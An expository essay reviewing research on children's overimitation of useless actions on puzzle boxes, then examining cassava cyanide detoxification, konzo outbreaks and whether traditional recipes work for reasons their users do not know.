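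Speidel (2020) found that preschoolers copied useless actions even when they knew a shorter method. They first watched a video of an efficient two-step method and used it successfully. They then watched a video of a four-step method with useless actions and copied those actions on the same box. The children in Schleihauf's experiment watched live demonstrations, which could be one reason the results differed, but neither experiment tested this.

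Wood and colleagues gave 167 five-year-olds a transparent box in which either a sweeper or a drawer could drop a capsule containing a sticker to a lower level, behind a small door. Of these children, 104 started without a demonstration, and 74 of them solved the box twice. The remaining 63 of the 167 first watched a puppet release the capsule, move the same mechanism another five times for no reason, and then open the door.

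In a second phase, some children in each group watched the puppet demonstrate the box, while others watched it do nothing. Afterwards, children who had solved the box themselves performed a median of 0 useless actions out of five, compared with 1 for those who had started with a demonstration. This comparison overstates the effect of prior knowledge, because 21 of the self-taught children never saw the useless actions.

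The self-taught children who did see the extra movements are more informative. Thirty-two watched the puppet use the mechanism they had not chosen, with the five extra movements. The number who made a useless movement rose from 6 before the demonstration to 16 after it. Another 21 watched the puppet use the method they had discovered. Six of them, who had already got the sticker twice without any useless movement, now made at least one.

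Such figures depend on how researchers score the copying. Marin, Richert and Fong (2026), in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children’s overimitation*, note that many researchers record only whether a child performs an action, so doing it once counts the same as doing it five times. Among the 21 children just described, the number who performed a useless action did not rise significantly, but the total number of useless actions did. Marin and colleagues also conclude that considerable evidence shows familiarity with a device does not eliminate overimitation. Wood's results fit that conclusion, although they suggest that experience makes copying less common.

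Older children seem to make more use of what they can see. In *The interaction of social and perceivable causal factors in shaping ‘over-imitation’* (2018), Burdett, McGuigan and colleagues tested 165 children with the original pair of boxes. Each child watched one adult use the long method and another use the short one. Six- and seven-year-olds copied more with the opaque box than with the transparent one, but whether the box was transparent made no reliable difference to four- and five-year-olds. The younger children's behaviour fits automatic encoding better than the older children's does. Burdett and colleagues also cite McGuigan and Robertson (2015) among the experiments in which children copied less after a second person showed them a more efficient method.

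### Copying a step that seems silly

In 2011, Kenward, Karlsson and Persson asked five-year-olds why they would do the extra step. Many could not say, although most could explain what a necessary step was for. A child who believed that the prize would not come out without the extra step could easily have given that as the reason, so the children's uncertainty is evidence against their holding that belief.

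Lyons and colleagues could reply that the belief is implicit, and that a child may act on it without being able to state it. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* also notes that the interviews included only children who overimitated, so they could not show whether copiers and non-copiers judged the step differently.

*The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* makes that comparison with objects the children already knew. Still, 62% copied a useless action at least once, and older children did so more than younger ones. Only after their own turn did the children rate how sensible or silly each action was, so the questions could not influence their copying. Those who had copied an action rated it as sillier than those who had left it out. If they had copied it because they falsely believed it was needed, they should have rated it as more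 sensible.

This result does not refute automatic encoding, which applies to unfamiliar objects. Many children in the training by Lyons and colleagues also recognised useless steps on familiar containers. But the ratings show that children can overimitate without being wrong about causes. Marsh (2019) found more copying on novel boxes than on familiar ones. Mistaken beliefs about causes may explain some of that difference, though a new object could also make children less sure how others expect them to use it.

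Lyons and colleagues predicted that overimitation would increase from infancy to early childhood, as children learn more from other people. According to Wood and colleagues, it keeps increasing into adulthood. This is another difficulty for the view that overimitation is mainly a mistake about how boxes work, because adults understand simple devices better than four-year-olds do and so should overimitate less.

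Children also copy actions that change nothing, such as the finger-traced gestures in Clay and Tennie's experiment. Lyons and colleagues suggest that children record the changes an adult makes to an object, but these gestures didn't change the box. A child might still think the gestures have an effect, perhaps through a hidden sensor, but that causal belief would differ from thinking that a bolt is in the way.

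A belief about what opens a box also should not depend much on the occasion. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2015) found that children treated useless actions differently depending on whether someone was acting in the same context as the original demonstration, and they conclude that overimitation is not automatic and inflexible. A child may still plausibly copy a step on an unfamiliar device because she mistakenly believes it is needed, especially before she has seen the device work any other way. But that cannot be her reason if she judged the step silly before copying it. She might then copy it because she thinks people are supposed to open the box that way, or because she wants to do it together with the person who showed her.

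## The extra step as a rule or a sign of belonging

A child who knows that a step does nothing may still have a reason to perform it. By the earlier rule, copying is worthwhile when *p* × *L*, the expected loss from leaving out the step, is greater than the effort *c*. Social explanations add a benefit *s*, which the child gets from performing the step whether or not it works:

*p* × *L* + *s* > *c*

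If *s* is greater than *c*, copying is worthwhile even when the child is sure the step is useless (*p* = 0). Psychologists disagree about where *s* comes from. Some think the child is following a rule about how people ought to open the box, and others think she copies because she wants to be like the adult or wants the adult to like her.

### How a useless step becomes part of the task

Kenward, Karlsson and Persson proposed the first explanation in 2011, that children take the actions an adult demonstrates as norms. A norm is a standard that people in a group expect one another to follow, and breaking it counts as a mistake. Before their own turn, most of the three- and five-year-olds they interviewed said they meant to do the unnecessary action as well as the necessary one. According to Hoehl and colleagues, the children seemed to think the unnecessary action ought to be done, but could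 not say whether custom or practical sense required it.

Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy explained how such a rule could arise. Suppose an adult taps a box with a stick, then opens its door, and a prize comes out. A child may think the activity is getting the prize. Tapping and opening are then only means, and she can drop or replace either as long as she gets the prize. Or she may think the activity is tapping, opening and getting the prize, in that order. Tapping is then part of the activity, and someone who skips it has not done the activity properly, even if they get the prize. Similarly, a footballer who carries the ball over the line in his arms has not scored, even though the ball is in the goal.

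On this account, a child can copy the tap without any false belief about the box, as long as she counts the tap as part of the activity. The setting influences whether she does. In an experiment by Southgate, Chevallier and Csibra (2009), an adult used a particular style of movement to take a toy animal to a house. Children copied the style more often if they had learned beforehand that the house was the animal's home. These children already knew where the animal was going, so the style was the new information, and they apparently took it to be the point. A useless step on a puzzle box may stand out in the same way, because getting the prize does not explain it.

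Herrmann, Legare and colleagues describe a similar shift as taking a "ritual stance", in which a person looks to custom to explain an action because no physical reason is available. People are more likely to take this stance when an action is repeated or when they see several people do it the same way. Watson-Jones and colleagues (2014) found that preschoolers copied more closely when the actions left the objects exactly as they had started.

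If a child taps only because she thinks it helps open the door, she should stop once she learns that the door opens without it, and she should not care whether anyone else taps. If she thinks the tap is required for its own sake, she should keep doing it after learning that it is useless, do it even when there is no prize left to get, and object when someone else leaves it out. Habit could explain why she keeps tapping, but not why she corrects other people.

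### Protests against a puppet

In Kenward (2012) and Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013), preschoolers watched a puppet take a turn at the box and often criticised it when it left out the useless step. They described the shorter method as wrong, and some protested even after the puppet had achieved the goal. A child who believed the step was necessary might warn the puppet that it was about to fail, but she would have little reason to complain after it had succeeded.

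Hoehl and colleagues report that children copied the useless step more, and protested more when the puppet omitted it, if the adult had presented the sequence as a conventional activity instead of a way to get a result. The mechanism was the same in both cases, so a mistaken belief about how it worked should have produced the same behaviour.

These experiments may have encouraged children to protest. *Social Learning in the Real-World* points out that Kenward's warm-up session encouraged children to watch an adult, do the same and help correct the puppet's mistakes. The demonstrator then told the child and the puppet to watch. These instructions may also have led the children to think copying was the task. They do not explain why children in other experiments protested more when the adult presented the same actions as a convention.

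The word "ought" is also ambiguous. Kenward notes that people ought, in a practical sense, to do whatever achieves their goal, so a child who tells the puppet it is wrong might mean only that its method is unreliable. This reading is less likely when the child protests after the puppet has succeeded, though the child could think the puppet was lucky.

Nielsen, Kapitány and Elkins (2015) tested the causal explanation more directly by having the adult perform the unnecessary actions after achieving the goal. In Nielsen, Tomaselli and Kapitány (2018), the adult performed such actions without any goal. Children copied them at high rates in both experiments. Because the goal had already been achieved or there was none, these results are stronger evidence against a causal mistake than copying on a transparent box. They do not show that the children were following a rule, since the children may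 have wanted to be like the adult or simply enjoyed the movements. Copying actions that have no goal also falls outside the strict definition of overimitation.

*Imitation in Chinese Preschool Children* (Wang and Meltzoff, 2020) describes an experiment with bead necklaces that gives more direct evidence that children treat the extra step as a rule. An adult touched each bead to her forehead before threading it. Children copied this only when she presented it as a norm, with words such as "everyone here always does this". Her words suggested a rule, but the children may also have inferred from them what she wanted them to do.

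Herrmann, Legare and colleagues found that children aged three to six copied more closely after watching two people perform the same actions in parallel than after watching one person twice or two people in turn. Rizvanović, Király and Sebanz (2025), in *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children’s Imitation*, expected even closer copying when two people worked together, since cooperation might make an action look more like a shared custom. They tested 101 children of the same ages with a box that one or two people could operate. The demonstration included a useless step, which the children copied about equally often after individual and joint demonstrations, whether or not it required coordination. Perhaps children take agreement between people, rather than cooperation, as the sign of a custom. But the box was wooden and opaque, so many children may have thought the step was necessary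 in every condition, which would have hidden any effect of cooperation.

### Copying to be like someone

Over and Carpenter argue that children may copy to learn how to get a result or to get on with the person they are copying. Nielsen and Blank (2011) emphasise the second reason. On their account, a child who repeats an adult's useless step shows that she is like the adult, so the benefit *s* depends on the adult rather than on a rule about the box.

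Nielsen and Blank showed children two adults opening a box, one with unnecessary actions and the other without. One adult then left, and the other handed the box to the child. Children performed the unnecessary actions when the adult who had shown them stayed, and skipped them when that adult had left. Beliefs about how the box works do not explain this result well, because all the children had seen both methods and the box works the same way whichever adult leaves. A general rule about the box does not explain it well either, because the rule should hold whoever is in the room.

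Younger children also seem to copy for an audience. Gellén and Buttelmann gave the same imitation task to children of 14, 18, 24 and 36 months. The youngest left out an odd method when the adult had been forced to use it, but children stopped being selective in this way during the second year. The older children often looked at the adult while copying her or just afterwards, and Gellén and Buttelmann think they were checking that she had noticed.

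A wish to be like the adult does less to explain why children protest when a puppet leaves out the extra step. Kenward argues that the child would have to assume that the adult wants everyone to use her method, and feel responsible for making sure that they do. That amounts to thinking the step is a norm. The wish to be like the adult also does not explain why children copy more when the same kind of task is presented as a convention.

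Children also copy adults who have made no attempt to befriend them. In the 2014 experiment by Hoehl, Zettersten and others, some five-year-olds first saw the long method from an adult who had played with them and spoke to them. Others saw it from a stranger who never spoke to them or looked them in the eye. Each child then used the box alone, and both groups copied the useless actions about equally often.

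Friendliness mattered only once a second adult showed the short method. As the previous section described, children were more willing to follow her if she engaged with them, even when the first adult had also been communicative, so loyalty to the first adult does not explain the pattern. The children may have wanted to please whoever had engaged with them most recently, or the second adult may simply have held their attention better.

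Such results also count against the idea that overimitation depends on teaching. In Csibra and Gergely's theory of natural pedagogy, children expect general knowledge from an adult who makes eye contact and addresses them. Wang and Meltzoff tested this with 210 four-year-olds in Xuzhou, China. For each of four objects, an adult performed three arbitrary acts before the one that worked, such as stroking a doorbell with a make-up brush before ringing it. Her smiles, eye contact and warm voice did not significantly affect the children's copying, but handling the objects for 30 seconds beforehand did.

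Wang and Meltzoff predicted that teaching cues would matter little in China, because parents there rarely use them the way Western parents do. But the Western children in the 2014 experiment were just as willing to copy an uncommunicative adult at first, so the explanation need not be specific to China.

Children copy robots too. In *Preschoolers’ Motivation to Over-Imitate Humans and Robots* (2020), Schleihauf, Hoehl and colleagues showed five- and six-year-olds videos of either a woman or a small humanoid robot taking a marble from a transparent box, first by the long method, then by the short one, then by the long one again. After each demonstration, the children took a turn and used the method they had just seen, copying the robot as much as the woman.

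The third turn is the most informative because the children, who had just taken out a marble without the useless steps, added those steps again after one more demonstration. Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that overimitation can have a social motive. This motive need not be a wish to befriend another human, but children may still have treated the robot as a social partner, since it had a voice and lit eyes and greeted them. The result differs from Schleihauf's earlier finding that children who learned the short method first rarely adopted the long one. In the robot experiment, the children began with the long method, which may have led them to think the game was to do whatever the demonstrator did.

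### Copying first and choosing later

Neither social account easily explains why children copy some useless actions more than others when they are on their own. Five-year-olds often push a useless lever on the box but seldom clap beforehand, although clapping is just as good a way to follow a rule or resemble an adult. *A dual-process perspective on over-imitation* (Schleihauf and Hoehl, 2020) addresses this by proposing that children copy through two different processes.

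One process is blanket copying, in which the child repeats what she saw, with little mental effort, without asking whether it is necessary. In the other, the child notices that a step has no practical purpose and decides whether to perform it based on whether she mainly wants the prize or has a social goal. A lever on the box tends to trigger blanket copying because it looks like it does something, while a clap makes the child decide because it plainly has no effect on the box.

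Blanket copying differs from automatic causal encoding because the child need not believe that the step is necessary. She has not considered whether it is, so she can copy the step and still call it silly when someone asks her about it later. The *Social Modulation* experiment in the previous section found children who did both. The account also explains why children copy disconnected gestures more readily when an adult stays in the room or describes the gestures as a custom, because the social setting can change a child's decision once she is deliberating.

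The account predicts that the demonstrator's character will make little difference at first, at least for actions on the box. It will matter more once the child has seen a shorter method, because the child then has to choose between methods. The 2019 review by Hoehl and colleagues, published a year before this account, predicted instead that children would copy little from someone they disliked, whatever the situation.

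Schleihauf and Hoehl, in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (2021), tested their account with 89 children, mostly five years old. In two of the three groups, each child coloured pictures with three adults. One adult tore up another's picture and threw it away, and the third comforted the victim and gave her a new one. Then either the helper or the adult who had torn the picture demonstrated the long method, with the clap, lever, palm tap and button described earlier, and the child used the box alone. The other of these two adults then demonstrated the short method, and the child used the box alone again. Children in the third group used the box once, without a demonstration.

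The table gives the average number of useless actions, out of four.

| Group | After the long method | After the short method |
|---|---|---|
| Helper showed the long method (28) | 2.14 | 1.21 |
| Adult who tore the picture showed the long method (33) | 1.61 | 0.97 |
| No demonstration, one turn only (28) | 0.60 | – |

The children copied the adult who had torn the picture, performing more useless actions than children who had seen no demonstration. They copied her somewhat less than other children copied the helper, but the difference was not significant (P = 0.23). Overimitation therefore probably doesn't require a wish to be like a particular adult. However, the children may have already forgiven her by the time they copied her.

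The second prediction failed. The gap between the groups should have widened after the children saw the short method, but it narrowed from 0.53 to 0.24 actions, and the change was not statistically significant (P = 0.51). Schleihauf and Hoehl acknowledge this and rely on comparisons with the group that saw no demonstration. After the short method, children who had first watched the helper still performed significantly more useless actions than that group (P = 0.006), while those who had first watched the other adult did not (P = 0.075). But one of these comparisons can be significant and the other not, even if the helper and other-adult groups don't really differ, and comparing those two groups directly showed no significant difference (P = 0.63).

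The lever was also a poor measure of copying, because half the children who had seen no demonstration pushed it. The proportion was only slightly higher after a demonstration of the long method (16 of 28 and 19 of 33). The button was a much better measure, since only 3 of 28 children pressed it without a demonstration, compared with 23 of 28 and 22 of 33 after one.

The results for tapping the rod against the palm weakly support the account. After the long method, 15 of 28 children copied this action from the helper and 8 of 33 from the adult who had torn the picture. A difference here is consistent with the account, because tapping the palm does not touch the box and should make children deliberate from the start. But this is only one of four actions, and it was picked out after the results were known.

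Other experiments also suggest that a demonstrator's conduct has little effect on copying. Schleihauf and Hoehl describe one by Wilks and colleagues in which children aged four to eight saw two equally inefficient methods and preferred their own group's method, even after members of the group had behaved badly. In another experiment, in the Australian communities of Borroloola and Brisbane, copying did not depend on whether the demonstrator had behaved well. Belonging to the same group as the demonstrator may therefore influence copying more than liking the demonstrator does.

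### Zoo visitors

In most of these experiments, the participants know that an adult has arranged the task for them. *Social Learning in the Real-World* describes an experiment that removed this cue. The researchers placed the transparent box among other interactive games at Edinburgh Zoo. When a visitor came near, a woman posing as another visitor went through the usual steps, useless ones first, and pulled out a note. She laughed at the note, reset the box and moved away. She did this once, without teaching the visitor.

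Of 100 visitors who then got the note out themselves, 84 performed all or part of the useless sequence. Only 18 of 121 visitors who had not seen the woman did so. The researchers found no significant differences between children aged four to nine, children aged ten to fifteen and adults. Of the 84 who removed the bolt after the demonstration, 78 pushed or dragged it as the woman had.

The researchers doubt that social motives explain this result, because the woman was a stranger who had left and had put no pressure on anyone. They also doubt that visitors inferred a norm from watching one person once. They prefer the "copy now, refine later" proposal described earlier. Sixteen people left out the whole useless sequence, which suggests that this tendency is flexible, and that flexibility is harder to reconcile with automatic causal encoding.

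The visitors may still have treated the pokes as a rule, because the box stood among games, and people at a game may assume that an awkward step is part of playing it, even if they haven't seen a whole community play it that way. The researchers asked visitors whether they had realised they were in an experiment and who they thought the woman was, but not whether they thought the pokes helped. The tunnel that held the note was opaque, so visitors could not look inside to check.

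The comparison was also not fully random, because some visitors reached the box before the woman could begin and were counted in the no-demonstration group. They may have been more inclined to work things out for themselves, but this is unlikely to explain a difference between 15% and 84%.

### Growing up and remembering more

Hoehl and colleagues report that 23-month-olds copy almost none of the useless actions on the transparent puzzle box. Copying rises sharply between late infancy and the preschool years, then more slowly, and adults copy nearly every action. The increase could reflect a growing understanding of norms or a stronger wish to fit in.

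The growth in overimitation with age could also reflect better memory. A demonstration with useless steps is usually longer than one without them, and a young child may leave some steps out because she cannot remember the whole sequence. Speidel, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing imitation*, separated length from usefulness with a puzzle box that they could lock or unlock. The demonstration always had four steps, but two of them released the lock in one version and did nothing in the other. Older preschoolers copied more than younger ones in both versions. Some of the growth in overimitation therefore seems to be growth in copying generally, which does not need to be explained by norms.

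Speidel and colleagues also describe an experiment by Subiaul and Schilder, in which three- and four-year-olds learned to touch pictures on a screen in a certain order. The adult always tapped one picture twice, although the second tap had no effect. Children were more likely to copy both the order and the double tap when there were two pictures than when there were three. A child who left out the useless tap may therefore have had too much to remember, and was not necessarily being more rational.

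In an experiment by Simpson and Riggs, however, children who had to wait before using a puzzle box were more likely to omit the useless insertion than the useful one. It is not clear why they would forget the useless one first if they had recorded both as equally necessary. They may have understood from the beginning that it was irrelevant, or they may have rebuilt the sequence from what they remembered of the goal.

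The usual increase with age also disappears in some familiar tasks. Freier and colleagues (2015) added irrelevant actions to everyday sequences such as making a sandwich, and five-year-olds copied fewer of them than three-year-olds did. When the researchers helped the children plan, both groups copied almost none. This suggests that a three-year-old who includes a pointless step while making a sandwich may have lost track of what she is doing, rather than be following a norm or trying to be like someone else.

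### Where people copy less

The age pattern varies between societies. Berl and Hewlett (2015) tested the Aka, hunter-gatherers in the Central African Republic, and their Ngandu farming neighbours. Hoehl and colleagues report that Aka children aged four to seven copied almost no useless actions, about as few as Western two-year-olds. Ngandu children of the same ages copied many more. Aka adults copied as much as Western adults, so the Aka do develop the habit, but later.

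Nielsen and Tomaselli found overimitation among Bushman children in southern Africa, so a hunting and gathering tradition does not explain the difference by itself. Hewlett, Berl and Roulette suggest that an egalitarian society and its way of raising children may delay the behaviour. If Aka adults seldom tell children how things must be done, a child has less reason to treat every step as a rule. This explanation is plausible but untested. Separate teams studied the Aka and the Bushman children, so some of the contrast could come from differences in their methods.

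Clegg and Legare compared children in Vanuatu, an island nation in the South Pacific, with children in the United States, and found more specific support for the idea of norms. Children in both countries copied closely when an adult presented the actions as a convention, but children in Vanuatu copied more than American children when she presented them as a way to get a result. In a related study, parents in Vanuatu were more likely than American parents to regard conformity as intelligent and good behaviour. Children there may learn that doing things the accepted way matters even in practical tasks.

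Kline, Gervais and colleagues (2020), in *Irrelevant-action imitation is short-term and contextual*, tested 86 people in Yasawa, Fiji, and 95 in Huatasani, Peru. In Yasawa, copying increased through childhood and then levelled off, as in most Western samples. In Huatasani, it rose and then fell with age, and adults copied fewer useless actions than any other group in the study. Overimitation therefore does not always persist into adulthood, and better memory cannot explain a decline.

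Participants in both places used the puzzle box after a video demonstration and again a month later. The second time, they performed fewer useless actions but as many useful ones, and were as successful as before. Kline and colleagues conclude that copying the useless steps serves a short-term purpose. If people had learned a lasting rule for using the box, they would probably have kept those steps. But memory could again explain the result, since the useless steps may be easier to forget.

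The evidence from individual differences is less clear. If a wish to connect with others drives overimitation, autistic children, who often differ in social motivation, might copy fewer useless steps. Marsh and colleagues (2013) found this, as did Vivanti and colleagues (2017) in a study of preschoolers, but two experiments by Nielsen and colleagues found no difference. Hoehl and colleagues suggest that differences in the children's abilities and the experimental procedures may explain the conflicting results.

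### When copying has a price

A child who copies for social reasons should stop when the disadvantages outweigh the benefits. The race against a puppet in the previous section seems to contradict this, because children kept performing useless steps while they were losing. Hoehl and colleagues suggest that the children thought the steps were rules of the game, which also applied to the puppet, and were trying to play fairly. One could test this by having the puppet win by openly skipping the steps, since children who thought the steps were rules should accuse it of cheating.

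McGuigan and Robertson (2015) found that most of the three- and four-year-olds they tested copied useless actions during the experiment, but used the efficient method once an adult had said the experiment was over. Lyons and his colleagues had found that children in a similar situation persisted more in copying the useless actions. The two results show that saving effort can matter to children once the formal task has ended, but they don't establish when it will.

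Harm to someone else has a clearer effect. In a study by Keupp and colleagues (2016), the useless action destroyed something the experimenter valued. Children copied it less often than when it caused no loss, whether the adult had presented the task as a convention or as a way to get a result. They also criticised a puppet less for leaving it out. Children who believed the step was physically necessary may have skipped it because the prize was not worth the damage, which could explain some of the drop in copying. It does not explain as easily why they criticised the puppet less. Their milder criticism fits the view that they were weighing a rule about how to do the task against a rule about not harming other people.

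## Food processing that works for reasons its users may not know

Skipping a step when preparing a poisonous plant can cripple someone, a much greater harm than losing a sticker, which is the most a child risks by skipping a step on a puzzle box. Joseph Henrich, a professor of human evolutionary biology, discusses such recipes in a chapter of *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), a chapter that the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reproduces at length. He argues that the recipes often work even though their users don't know how, and that users do well to copy every step on trust.

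People can use a recipe that works without understanding why it works, and even then they may not be following it on trust. Chemists can show that a recipe works, but finding out what cooks know and why they keep to the recipe requires asking or watching them, and there is much less evidence of this kind.

### How cassava releases cyanide

Henrich's main example is cassava, also called manioc, a shrub with starchy roots. According to The Conversation's *Cassava*, people domesticated it about 10,000 years ago on the southern edge of the Amazon basin. It grows in poor soil and survives drought, and its poison keeps insects and other pests away.

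The poison comes mostly from linamarin, a sugar compound that can release cyanide. Nzwalo and Cliff (2011), in *Konzo*, explain that linamarin sits in compartments inside the plant's cells, while linamarase, the enzyme that breaks it down, sits in the cell walls. The two mix when an insect's jaws or a cook's grater damages the tissue. The breakdown then has two steps:

linamarin + water → glucose + acetone cyanohydrin

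acetone cyanohydrin → acetone + hydrogen cyanide

The second step happens by itself if the mixture is not too acidic (above about pH 5) or is warmer than 35°C, and another enzyme can speed it up. Hydrogen cyanide evaporates easily, so much of it escapes into the air. A cook therefore has to let the poison form to get rid of it. Gut bacteria may still release cyanide from any linamarin that survives the cooking.

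Henrich describes the method of the Tukanoans, an indigenous people of the Colombian Amazon. The women scrape and grate the roots, then wash the pulp to separate it into liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid to make a drink. The starch and fibre sit for two more days before the women bake them.

Grating breaks the cells open. *Processing techniques to reduce toxicity and antinutrients of cassava* rates pounding or crushing as the most effective way to remove linamarin, because it brings linamarin and the enzyme together. Washing moves linamarin and cyanohydrin into the liquid, since both dissolve in water. Waiting gives the enzyme time to break down the linamarin left in the pulp. Boiling and baking break down cyanohydrin and drive off hydrogen cyanide, though this can be slow in sour food. In gari, a granular food made from fermented cassava, even heating to 100°C removes cyanohydrin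 only slowly.

Heat also destroys the enzyme. If a cook boils whole roots at the start, much of the linamarin is still intact when the enzyme stops working, so boiling alone does not make bitter cassava safe.

The anthropologist Darna Dufour and her colleagues measured the cyanide at each stage of Tukanoan processing. Mercier and Morin write in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?* that the cyanide fell at every stage until the amount left was negligible.

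*Total cyanide quantification in processing stages of cassava flour* reports measurements of a Brazilian cassava flour. The fresh root contained 160 mg of cyanide per kilogram, which fell to 149 after grinding, 68 after pressing and 5 after roasting. Grinding lowered the cyanide by only 7%, but without it there would be no pulp to press, and most of the linamarin would still be separate from its enzyme during roasting. Even someone with a laboratory could misjudge a step by measuring only how much cyanide it removes.

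### What a cook would notice

Henrich imagines a Tukanoan mother who examines her inherited cassava recipe and decides that its purpose is to remove the bitter taste. She leaves out some of the slower steps and finds that a much shorter method also removes the bitterness. Boiling is enough to prevent vomiting and diarrhoea, so nobody in her family falls ill after dinner. Tukanoan women spend about a quarter of their day detoxifying cassava, so the shorter method gives her more time for her children. Years or decades later, the family develops signs of chronic cyanide poisoning, such as goitre, nerve damage or paralysed legs. She would struggle to connect these with a food that, as far as she can tell, they have eaten safely for most of their lives.

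This mother is imaginary, but cassava can do harm that a parent could hardly trace to one missing step in preparing porridge. *Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide* describes research on schoolchildren in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from areas where cassava often causes paralysis. Even the children there who were not paralysed had poorer cognitive abilities than children from other areas.

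The story is less convincing about the early signs, because it depends on a cook finding a shortcut that removes all of them and leaves only the slow harm. In the best-documented case of shortened processing, however, the women had plenty of warning.

### Konzo and the road to Kinshasa

Konzo is a sudden, permanent stiffness and weakness of the legs that leaves some people unable to walk. It usually develops in less than a week, after several weeks of eating little but high-cyanide cassava, and mainly affects women of childbearing age and children over three. Nzwalo and Cliff count 6,788 reported cases up to 2009, including 3,459 in the DRC and 2,404 in Mozambique. Many cases go unreported, and an unofficial estimate put the number in the DRC at 100,000 in 2000. In Kahemba, in the south-west DRC, up to 20% of people in some villages reportedly have the disease, according to *Dietary cyanogen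 exposure and early child neurodevelopment*.

*Shortcuts in cassava processing and risk of dietary cyanide exposure in Zaire*, by Banea, Poulter and Rosling, compares villages in two regions of what is now the DRC. Konzo occurred in Bandundu but not in Bas-Zaire. Before 1975, women in the Bandundu villages soaked cassava roots for four or five nights, which softens them and helps break down the linamarin. Then a new highway opened to the capital, Kinshasa, and traders arrived with lorries. They asked for roots soaked for only two or three nights, because softer ones fell apart on the journey. The women soon shortened the soaking further, sometimes to a single night, so that they could sell more.

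In individual interviews, 47 of 50 women in Bandundu said they soaked their own family's cassava for three nights. But group discussions showed that during the dry season most families often ate short-soaked roots meant for sale. The women knew this food caused dizziness, headaches, vomiting and diarrhoea within hours. Health workers and local officials had also told people it might cause konzo. The women took the risk because they were very poor and needed cash quickly, and shortcuts had become a taboo subject.

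These women shortened a step that they knew mattered, whereas Henrich's imaginary mother dropped a step because she saw no point in it. More money would probably have helped the women more than greater trust in tradition.

But they could not have known how dangerous each shortcut was. Banea and colleagues asked two women to make flour in three shortened ways from a single harvest of very bitter roots. The table shows how much cyanide each flour could release, in milligrams per kilogram of dry flour. The totals include a little free hydrogen cyanide. The safe level under international guidelines is 10 milligrams per kilogram.

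| Method | From linamarin and similar compounds | From cyanohydrins | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One night's soaking, whole roots dried for four days | 11 | 95 | 115 |
| One night's soaking, pounded pieces dried for a few hours | 1 | 19 | 26 |
| Two nights' soaking, pounded pieces dried for eight hours | 179 | 3 | 185 |

The pieces from roots soaked for two nights contained seven times as much cyanide as those from roots soaked for one. The second night made the roots soft enough for the women to squeeze out most of the liquid, so the pieces dried quickly. Linamarin almost stops breaking down once the pulp is dry enough. The firmer one-night pieces stayed damp, which gave the enzyme more time to break down the linamarin.

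However, a higher total does not necessarily mean a more dangerous flour. Cyanohydrins release cyanide quickly in the small intestine, whereas linamarin does so only if suitable bacteria are present, so the flour from whole roots may have been the most harmful. The women also made only one batch by each method. Still, the experiment illustrates causal opacity well, because a cook may know that soaking removes poison but have no way to tell how the effects of soaking, pounding and drying will combine. Banea and colleagues suggest that the advice for Bandundu may be as simple as "Stick to grandmother's methods."

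Drought makes cassava roots more poisonous, sometimes so much that even the full traditional process leaves too much cyanide in them. In 1981 a severe drought in northern Mozambique led to more than 1,000 cases of konzo. In one village, 34 people in every 1,000 developed it that year, according to *Pattern and Epidemiology of Poisoning in the East African Region*.

Hans Rosling, who also worked on the Zaire study, was a district doctor in Mozambique at the time. A reader's comment under Mercier and Morin's article quotes his later account, in which he wrote that everyone had always known cassava needed three days of processing. That year the government was paying high prices for processed cassava, so farmers sold all they had, came home hungry and ate roots straight from the fields. He wrote that nobody had ever heard of anyone being poisoned, which fits Henrich's point that people don't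 see the danger when a recipe works. But the farmers skipped the processing because they were too hungry to wait, not because they had forgotten or rejected the recipe.

Konzo depends on protein intake as well as cyanide. The body uses sulphur from protein to make cyanide harmless, and cassava roots contain little protein. Nzwalo and Cliff find that every major epidemic combined high cyanide intake with a diet low in the amino acids that supply this sulphur, and *Revisiting Konzo Risk Factors in Three Areas Differently Affected by Spastic Paraparesis* also gives nutrition a prominent role. If two families took the same shortcut, therefore, only the poorer one might suffer, which would make the cause even harder to recognise.

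The evidence that cyanide causes konzo comes mainly from comparisons between communities, although some individual patients also had high levels of cyanide in their blood. Nzwalo and Cliff warn that no other source of cyanide is known to cause similar nerve damage. How the disease develops remains unclear.

*Tradition is smarter than you are*, from The Scholar's Stage, quotes a passage in which Henrich raises the objection that people could easily work out for themselves how to detoxify cassava. He replies that the Portuguese brought the plant to Africa without the Amazonian recipes, and chronic poisoning is still a problem there centuries later. This shows that effective recipes do not appear everywhere as soon as people need them. But women in Bandundu and Bas-Zaire had effective recipes, and poverty, trade, drought and war explain many of the outbreaks of poisoning better than a failure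 to discover how to prepare the root.

The Amazonian side of the comparison is also less certain than it looks. A forum post, *Manioc poisoning in Africa vs. indigenous Amazonian cultures*, quotes a finding that Tukanoans have none of the disorders associated with cassava in Africa. The post raises the possibility that their bodies, rather than their recipes, have adapted to cyanide, but gives no evidence. Diet is a simpler possible explanation, because people who eat enough fish or meat can tolerate more cyanide. Good processing may still be the main reason Tukanoans avoid these disorders, but the absence of disease does not prove that every step is essential.

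### Knowing about the poison

Many people who grow bitter cassava know that it is poisonous. Chiwona-Karltun, Brimer and colleagues (2004), in *Bitter taste in cassava roots correlates with cyanogenic glucoside levels*, report that Malawian farmers classify their varieties by how dangerous the raw roots are, and associate the danger with bitterness. That correlation makes taste a useful guide. In *Amazon's mouth-watering fifth flavour*, a cook named Baré warned students in her cassava class that the raw juice kills and told them to be very careful when boiling it down into a dark syrup.

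*Why "Bitter" Cassava?* (Wilson and Dufour 2002) notes that the Tukanoans mainly plant varieties high in cyanide, although varieties low in cyanide are available. *Reliance Upon a Toxic Staple Crop* (Wilson and Dufour 2017) concludes that higher yields may explain this preference. When Tukanoan women choose a variety, however, they think mainly about the food they want to make from it and less about its yield.

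People can know that a root is poisonous without knowing which step makes it safe. In Bandundu, Zaire, 90% of the women judged whether roots had soaked long enough by whether they had begun to float, 50% by bubbles and 26% by softness, but none mentioned a minimum number of nights. In Bas-Zaire, nearly all the women gave a minimum of four nights. People can follow a fixed minimum without understanding it, and it leaves less room for wishful thinking. Banea and colleagues found no shortcuts in the villages that had one.

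But Bas-Zaire also had better markets and less severe poverty. Its daily food was chikwangue, a steamed paste that requires soft, well-soaked roots. A woman who cut the soaking short would have ruined the paste, whether or not anyone was poisoned. In Bandundu, families ate a stiff porridge made from flour, which short-soaked roots could still produce.

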